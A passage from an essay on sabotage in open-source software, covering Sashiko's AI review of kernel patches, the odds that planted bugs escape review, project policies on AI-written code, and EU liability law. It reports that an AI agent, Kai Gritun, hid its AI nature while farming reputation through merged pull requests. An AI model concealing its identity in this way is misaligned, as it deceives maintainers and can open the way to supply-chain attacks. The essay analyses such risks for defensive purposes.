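AI tools can also do some of the reviewing. In March 2026, Roman Gushchin, a kernel developer at Google, announced Sashiko, a system that reviews every patch sent to the main Linux kernel mailing list and several others. Gushchin (2026) says in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* that it used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model.

Sashiko examines each patch in several passes. The first considers the patch's purpose, and the second checks whether the code matches its description. Later passes look for errors in logic, memory use, timing, security and the handling of hardware. The system then merges duplicate findings, discards those that the code contradicts, tries to verify the rest, and writes them up as an email. The second pass is particularly relevant to sabotage, since Jia Tan's change to libarchive did more than its description covered.

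Sashiko's developers tested the system on the bugs fixed by the 1,000 most recent kernel commits marked as fixes. It found 53.6% of them. The documentation says this is, in some sense, "already above the human level", because human reviewers had missed all of these bugs. But the comparison is unfair to people because the test left out the bugs that reviewers had caught before they entered the kernel.

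The rate of false alarms is less certain. Sashiko's documentation puts it well within 20%, based on a limited number of manual checks. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) describes a dispute between two of the kernel's memory-management developers. Andrew Morton wanted to make the reviews mandatory and cited a hit rate of about 60% on actual bugs. Lorenzo Stoakes replied that this figure counted whole reviews, not individual comments. A review with five complaints counts as a hit if one is right, even though the developer has to investigate four false alarms.

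Kozlowski (2026), in *Stop false review statements*, called the amount of noise unacceptable and objected that the bot had issued a formal statement of review, which only a human can make. According to a message in the same discussion, however, the developers of ext4, a Linux file system, found false alarms rare enough to have the reviews sent to their public mailing list, after a trial in which only authors and the maintainer saw them.

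*Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that by August, kernel developers were running several leading models on each patch to weed out false alarms. The 53.6% figure comes from a single older model, so the current detection rate is probably higher.

### Whether planting a bug is still worthwhile

A reviewer who catches 54% of planted bugs misses 46%, so a saboteur with unlimited throwaway accounts would need only about two attempts on average to get one through. But if each attempt requires an identity that took two years to build, losing about half of them is a serious setback.

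An innocent explanation protects a saboteur's reputation and makes intent hard to prove. Code review still works against a deniable flaw because a maintainer can fix it without knowing whether it was deliberate. For example, a maintainer who believes that a contributor broke a login check by mistake will still repair it.

A saboteur's chance of success also depends on how long the flaw has to last. Suppose a saboteur wants access for two years, and AI tools rescan the project every year and find half of the remaining flaws. A bug with a 46% chance of passing the first review then has about a 12% chance of surviving both that review and the two scans. Heartbleed and Debian's flaw each lasted roughly two years, which would be less likely with such scans. The scans are much less of a threat to a saboteur who needs access for only a week.

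These calculations assume that AI reviewers catch planted bugs as often as accidental ones. They may well catch planted bugs less often, because a saboteur can run the same public tools on the code before submitting it.

A reader of Techdirt's article questioned whether sabotage is worthwhile, because training an AI system to pose as a trusted insider seemed harder than training one to find existing bugs. An attacker can exploit an accidental bug without joining the project or leaving a record of having written it. But if AI review removes most accidental bugs, planting one becomes relatively more attractive.

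On balance, AI review probably makes a planted bug less valuable to someone who wants long-term access. Nobody has yet measured the effect on saboteurs, which would be difficult because most of them would presumably refuse to be studied.

### Who answers for AI-written code

The Linux kernel's current documentation requires the human submitter to review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution. AI agents may not add the "Signed-off-by" line that every patch needs. Linus Torvalds merged the policy on AI tools on February 10, 2026, according to the kernel's *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/coding-assistants.rst*. The rules on review, responsibility and sign-off remained when the maintainers agreed to drop the "Assisted-by" tag in October.

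The sign-off certifies that the contributor has the legal right to submit the code, not that the code is safe. The kernel's license also disclaims any warranty, so "full responsibility" mostly means that the contributor has to explain and fix the code and may lose the maintainers' trust.

In October 2026, Torvalds submitted ten patches that Anthropic's Claude Code had implemented. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reports that reviewers found a race condition, a bug that depends on the timing of events, and raised concerns about how the code freed memory. Torvalds handed further development to a colleague who had worked on the same problem. Reviewers could deal with the bug without asking whether Torvalds or Claude had introduced it.

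LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, adopted a stricter rule in early 2026. LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* describes the rule as a response to a growing number of AI-assisted nuisance contributions during 2025. The text was still under review on January 13, when Kleckner (2026) wrote of wanting to avoid further large changes in *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*.

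LLVM's policy requires contributors to read and review everything an AI tool produces before asking others to look at it, and to be able to answer questions about it. LLVM always treats the contributor as the author. It also bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval. The policy's main purpose is to save reviewers' time. LLVM calls a contribution "extractive" if reviewing it takes more effort than the contribution is worth to the project.

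Two other projects had already gone further. Gentoo, a Linux distribution, forbade contributions made with AI language tools in April 2024, citing concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. NetBSD, an operating system, decided in May 2024 to presume that AI-generated code was "tainted", mainly a concern about copyright, and to require written approval from its core team before anyone committed such code. Neither project adopted its rule to prevent sabotage, but all four policies affect what an accused contributor can say:

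| Project | Date of rule | AI-written code | What a contributor admits by blaming AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentoo | April 2024 | Forbidden | Breaking the ban |
| NetBSD | May 2024 | Needs the core team's written approval | Breaking the rule, unless the core team had approved |
| LLVM | Early 2026 | Allowed after human review | Breaking the rule, if they say they never read the code |
| Linux kernel | February 2026 | Allowed after human review | Breaking the rule, if they say they never read the code |

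At LLVM, Ana could say that the tool left out the login check, but she would still be the author under the project's rules. If she said she never read the code, she would be admitting that she broke those rules. She could instead say that she read it and missed the problem, which might be true. The rules give the project a reason to act even if it can't tell whether she meant harm.

Bans on AI-written code are hard to enforce. Kees Cook, a kernel developer who works on security, said in 2025 that a ban would be "not useful, realistic, nor enforceable", as LWN reported. Vlastimil Babka's objection that contributors can deny using AI applies just as much to a ban. Someone who replied to Babka on the kernel mailing list argued that maintainers who catch a contributor deceiving them will trust that person less and demand more of their later work. That prospect deters someone who hopes to contribute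 for years, but not someone who plans to disappear.

### Keeping strangers out

Some projects have made it harder for outsiders to contribute. In February 2026, GitHub gave projects settings to turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators. The second setting would have stopped the agent in the myNetwork case from submitting its pull request, but it would not have affected Jia Tan once he was a maintainer.

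At the end of January 2026, the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying people who reported vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wanted to remove the incentive to send in worthless reports, many of them AI-generated. The change applied to vulnerability reports rather than code, but the developers faced the same problem as code reviewers, since every plausible report takes time to check. The change also gives people who can find real flaws less reason to look for them in curl.

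A project that accepts code only from people it trusts still has to decide how newcomers can earn that trust. They usually do so by building a record of good contributions, perhaps to other projects.

### Kai Gritun's 103 pull requests

Contributors' records influence maintainers. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 40,214 pull requests and found that facts about the submitter were the dominant factor in whether a change got merged, for both people's and agents' pull requests.

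On February 1, 2026, an AI agent calling itself Kai Gritun opened a GitHub account. Apostol reports in *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* that within two weeks it had submitted 103 pull requests to 95 repositories. Maintainers merged several of them, including some in Nx, a build tool, and ESLint Plugin Unicorn, a set of checks for JavaScript code. The agent discussed its changes with reviewers and improved them. It did not disclose that it was an AI on its GitHub profile or its commercial website.

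The AI agent then emailed maintainers to offer paid services, using the merged changes as credentials. It admitted to being an AI in an email to Nolan Lawson, who maintains the database PouchDB and works for the security company Socket. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports Socket's warning that such "reputation farming" could prepare the way for supply chain attacks.

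Apostol reports no malicious code in the agent's contributions, and the agent apparently aimed to find customers. Apostol says it worked without human intervention, but somebody presumably set it up and expected to receive the payments. Even so, the case shows how easily someone can now build a record of contributions, which took Jia Tan more than two years.

A contributor's record of useful changes is stronger evidence of honesty when fewer saboteurs would take the trouble to build one. Suppose 60% of honest newcomers can show useful changes merged elsewhere, but only 6% of saboteurs can. An honest newcomer is then ten times as likely as a saboteur to have such a record. If AI tools let 40% of saboteurs produce a similar record, an honest newcomer is only 1.5 times as likely to have one, even though the changes themselves may be just as good as before.

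Some kinds of track record are harder to produce quickly. An AI agent cannot make a new account several years old or meet the other maintainers in person, although someone could steal an old account, as may have happened at Fedora. Years spent repairing one's own mistakes are also better evidence of good faith than many small merged changes, but they are not proof, because Jia Tan repaired some mistakes too.

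### Liability in the European Union

A contributor can lose their reputation or access under project rules, but those rules do not compensate anyone. Two recent European Union laws put duties on companies that sell software, whether or not anyone can prove sabotage.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, which include software and most devices that connect to a network. Manufacturers must design these products securely, release them without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and fix vulnerabilities found later during a support period that is normally at least five years. They must also take care when choosing third-party components, including open-source ones, and keep a list of the components in their software. For the most serious violations, authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

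The act entered into force in December 2024 and applies in stages. Since September 11, 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an attack exploiting a vulnerability in its product has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours and give more details within 72. Most of the other duties apply from December 11, 2027. Much work remains before then. Zorz reports that the vast majority of open-source applications come without a machine-readable list of their components.

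The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and lets people claim compensation for certain kinds of harm from defective software without proving negligence or malice. They must still prove the defect, the damage, and that one caused the other. A court can presume the defect if the company refuses to hand over relevant evidence, which gives companies a reason to keep good records. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that go on sale after that date, so as of early December nobody could yet have brought a claim under it.

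Suppose a company sells a home storage device that uses Ana's library, and an attacker exploits the missing login check to destroy a customer's family photos. The company must fix the flaw, tell Ana's project about it, and report the attack under the Cyber Resilience Act. Under the directive, the customer can claim compensation from the company. The company cannot avoid liability by showing that an AI tool wrote the code, or reduce what it owes because a criminal exploited the flaw.

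If Ana is an unpaid volunteer, neither law makes her pay. The Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to people who only contribute code to open-source projects that others are responsible for, or to open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Foundations and similar organizations that support open-source software for commercial use have lighter duties, such as having a security policy and cooperating with authorities, and are exempt from the act's fines. The directive excludes open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product can be liable for the software's defects.

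These laws would leave many victims of a backdoor without compensation. Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data that they do not use professionally. A spy who copies a company's files without damaging anything would cause none of these. Other national laws might help the company, but it would probably have to prove more.

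### Objections to holding contributors responsible

Strict rules may drive away honest volunteers. Someone who offers a free bug fix may not want to answer for it indefinitely, and a newcomer who finds pull requests closed may never come back. LLVM tries to reduce the problem by encouraging beginners to start with small changes they fully understand. The European exemptions should also help, provided volunteers know about them. But losing contributors also harms security. xz was vulnerable partly because Collin had so little help, and rules that leave more maintainers in his position could make those maintainers more willing to accept help from another attacker like Jia Tan.

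Holding contributors responsible also requires knowing who they are. A project can revoke the access of someone using a false name, such as "Jia Tan", but a court cannot make an unidentified person pay damages or go to prison. Since 2023 the Linux kernel has required contributors to use a "known identity", which can be a pseudonym. Even a strict real-name rule would not stop someone with convincing false papers, and it would exclude honest people who have good reasons to hide their names. A better option is to extend responsibility to the maintainer who accepted the code and the company that sold it, since they are usually easier to find.

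Trusted insiders are a harder problem, because they may be the reviewers. Davis Lu had worked at Eaton for more than a decade before he sabotaged its systems. Requiring a second approval for everyone, however senior, makes insider sabotage harder, but a well-disguised flaw can still pass. The hypocrite commits study is of limited use for estimating how often insiders' flaws pass review, because its patches came from strangers.

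A contributor can be responsible for a flaw without having planted it. A project can require a contributor to repair their code, or refuse their future work, on much weaker evidence than a criminal court would need to find that they intended damage. This is reasonable as long as the project keeps responsibility separate from intent. If projects treat everyone responsible for a flaw as a suspected saboteur, honest programmers will have good reason to hide their mistakes and delete the logs that could have cleared them.
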